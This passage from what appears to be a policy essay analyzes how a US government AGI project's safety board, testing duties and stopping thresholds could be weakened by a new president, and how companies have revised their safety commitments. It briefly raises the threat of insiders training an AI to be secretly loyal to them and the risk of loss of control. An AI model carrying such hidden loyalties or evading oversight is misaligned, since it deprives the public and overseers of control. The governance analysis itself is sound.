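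A change of strategy can also make a project safer. If Congress followed the commission's recommendation as written, the project would begin with no required tests. If a new president then added Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints, that would reverse the original strategy but make the project safer.

Even good rules would need revision, because the science of testing AI is young. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at a fixed number of training operations, which can become outdated within a few years as training becomes more efficient. It makes more sense for Congress to write the duty to test and report the results into law, and to let experts update the tests.

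Hastings-Woodhouse's plan makes stopping easier than continuing. One worried engineer or the president could have a training run halted, but resuming it would take a supermajority of the board. This imbalance makes sense if a mistaken halt delays the project by a few weeks and a mistaken decision to continue could be catastrophic. People who expect China to build AGI soon would consider that delay much more harmful, which is probably the main disagreement between Hastings-Woodhouse and the commission.

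A project that elected leaders could not control would bring a different danger, because insiders could abuse their power. Forethought's 2024 research note concludes, with great uncertainty, that putting all Western AGI development into one project would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. With no rival projects, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A small group inside might even train the AI to be secretly loyal to them without anyone else being able to tell.

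Forethought also doubts that checks on a single project would hold. Competing companies limit one another whether they want to or not, but a lone project's checks would be "a matter of policy," and so easier to drop. Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it became very powerful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt, reaches a similar judgment in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It rates the risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders as low under a US national project, but the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high.

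As with other insulated programs, these objections apply less to the people who test the system than to those who build and use it, provided the testers can only block a dangerous step and report what they find. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to limit her board to technical safety, leaving strategy and diplomacy to others. She admits that the line is blurred, because fear of falling behind an adversary could affect how much risk the board accepts. A board that could stop the project indefinitely would also have power over national strategy, whatever its legal mandate.

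### A project that starts in 2027 and changes hands in 2029

Suppose Congress creates an AGI project in the Energy Department in 2027, with roughly the design that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. A five-member board must approve each major step. The law requires safety tests but leaves their content to the project, which also sets most of its own stopping thresholds. Companies do most of the work under contract, and Congress provides several years of money in advance. Both parties would have agreed to the law, because Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and Trump would have to sign it.

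A new president takes office on January 20, 2029, and wants to move faster.

| Part of the strategy | On the first day | Within a year | Only through Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rules | Suspend tests that rest on orders or internal policy | Write easier tests that still satisfy the law | End the legal duty to test |
| Stopping thresholds | Raise those the project set for itself | Replace the people who judge whether a model has crossed one | Change any threshold in the law |
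| Board | Probably fire its members | Fill the seats, with the Senate's consent | Let the project continue without the board's approval |
| Staff | Replace the project's political leaders | Make more career staff easier to fire; end or rewrite contracts | Remove civil service protection from everyone else |
| Budget | Order a review of new spending | Move money from testing to training where the law allows | Cancel the money or add more |

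A project's rules for testing its own models would be easier to change than most federal regulations, because the law on rulemaking exempts military functions, contracts and an agency's own management. These rules would probably fall under one of those exemptions, so a memo might be enough to change them. The legal duty to test would remain, but a brief, easy test might satisfy it.

A stopping threshold written into law would be much firmer, at least formally. But someone has to decide whether a model has crossed it, and the new president would choose that person's boss. It is also unclear who could sue if the project ignored the threshold. An ordinary citizen would have trouble showing that the violation had harmed them personally, and most of the evidence might be secret.

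Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the audits. But Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

The board looks like the weakest part, because its members could probably no longer rely on fixed terms after the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter, which came nine months after Hastings-Woodhouse published her plan. But if the law forbade a major training run without the board's approval, firing them all would stop the project. Reagan could use vacancies to slow the Synthetic Fuels Corporation because he disliked it, whereas a president who wanted the project to move quickly would need the seats filled. The law on acting officials generally does not cover boards of this kind, so the replacements would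 need Senate confirmation, which often takes months.

The Senate would then be the real safeguard. If the president's party controlled it, a compliant board could be in place by the end of 2029. Reserving two seats for the other party and requiring four votes out of five would force the president to win over at least one member from outside the president's party, but would also let two members block the project for years.

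Staff could leave or lose their posts without any change in the law. Most would work for contractors, and the government can usually end or renegotiate a contract. Staff who warned about a danger would have some protection as whistleblowers, but for contractors the danger to public health or safety must be "substantial and specific". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this may be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree so much about the risk. She wants Congress to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

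Multiyear funding would not protect the tests unless Congress gave them their own budget line. When Congress appropriates one sum for a whole program, the agency can usually decide how to divide it, so the new leaders could move money from testing to training without illegally withholding funds. The new president's first full budget would cover the fiscal year starting in October 2029. Congress could refuse to cut testing in that budget, but by that October the project might already have spent nine months with fewer testers.

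The most serious first-day decision might be to deploy an existing model rather than to change a rule. By 2029 the project could have finished models in storage. Where the law did not require the board's consent, the president could order the military to start using one, or give a model access to government networks. Congress kept Constellation's contracts alive in 2010 and could have restarted the work later, but it could not reliably take back a model that someone had copied, or undo what the model had already done. A law that covered only training would not cover these decisions, so the checkpoints on use and new permissions matter at least as much as those on training.

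If Trump instead created the project by executive order, as he did the Genesis Mission, nearly everything in the table's last column would move to the first-day column, except the money and civil service protections.

### Do companies keep their promises better?

If the government does not build AGI, private companies probably will, and they also rewrite their safety commitments. Three changes in 2025 and 2026 are well documented:

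- In February 2025 Google removed a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.
- In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would announce any such change publicly and first check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
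- In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version dropped that firm commitment, and the company argued that pausing alone would help little if less careful developers kept going.

None of these companies had changed owners or chief executives. Anthropic's change was also less sudden than it looked, because its policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it, as Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025. She thinks a government project would have an advantage here, since a single set of stopping thresholds would apply to everyone and no American rival could gain by ignoring them.

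A single national project would avoid the pressure of competition between the country's AI companies, but competition with China could put the same pressure on it. Competition between companies can also improve safety, since they have reason to examine one another's systems and to look more responsible than their rivals. If one company weakens its rules, the others can keep theirs, whereas a change at a single national project would affect all the country's most advanced AI at once.

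The government has so far been no steadier than the companies. Federal policy on testing AI changed direction in January 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, and the Super Intelligence Force is due to propose more changes in early 2027. The companies' changes are also easier to see, because California requires large developers to publish any major change to their safety plans, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A secret federal project would probably not have to follow that law, so the public might learn that the project had weakened a test only if Congress had required it to report such changes.
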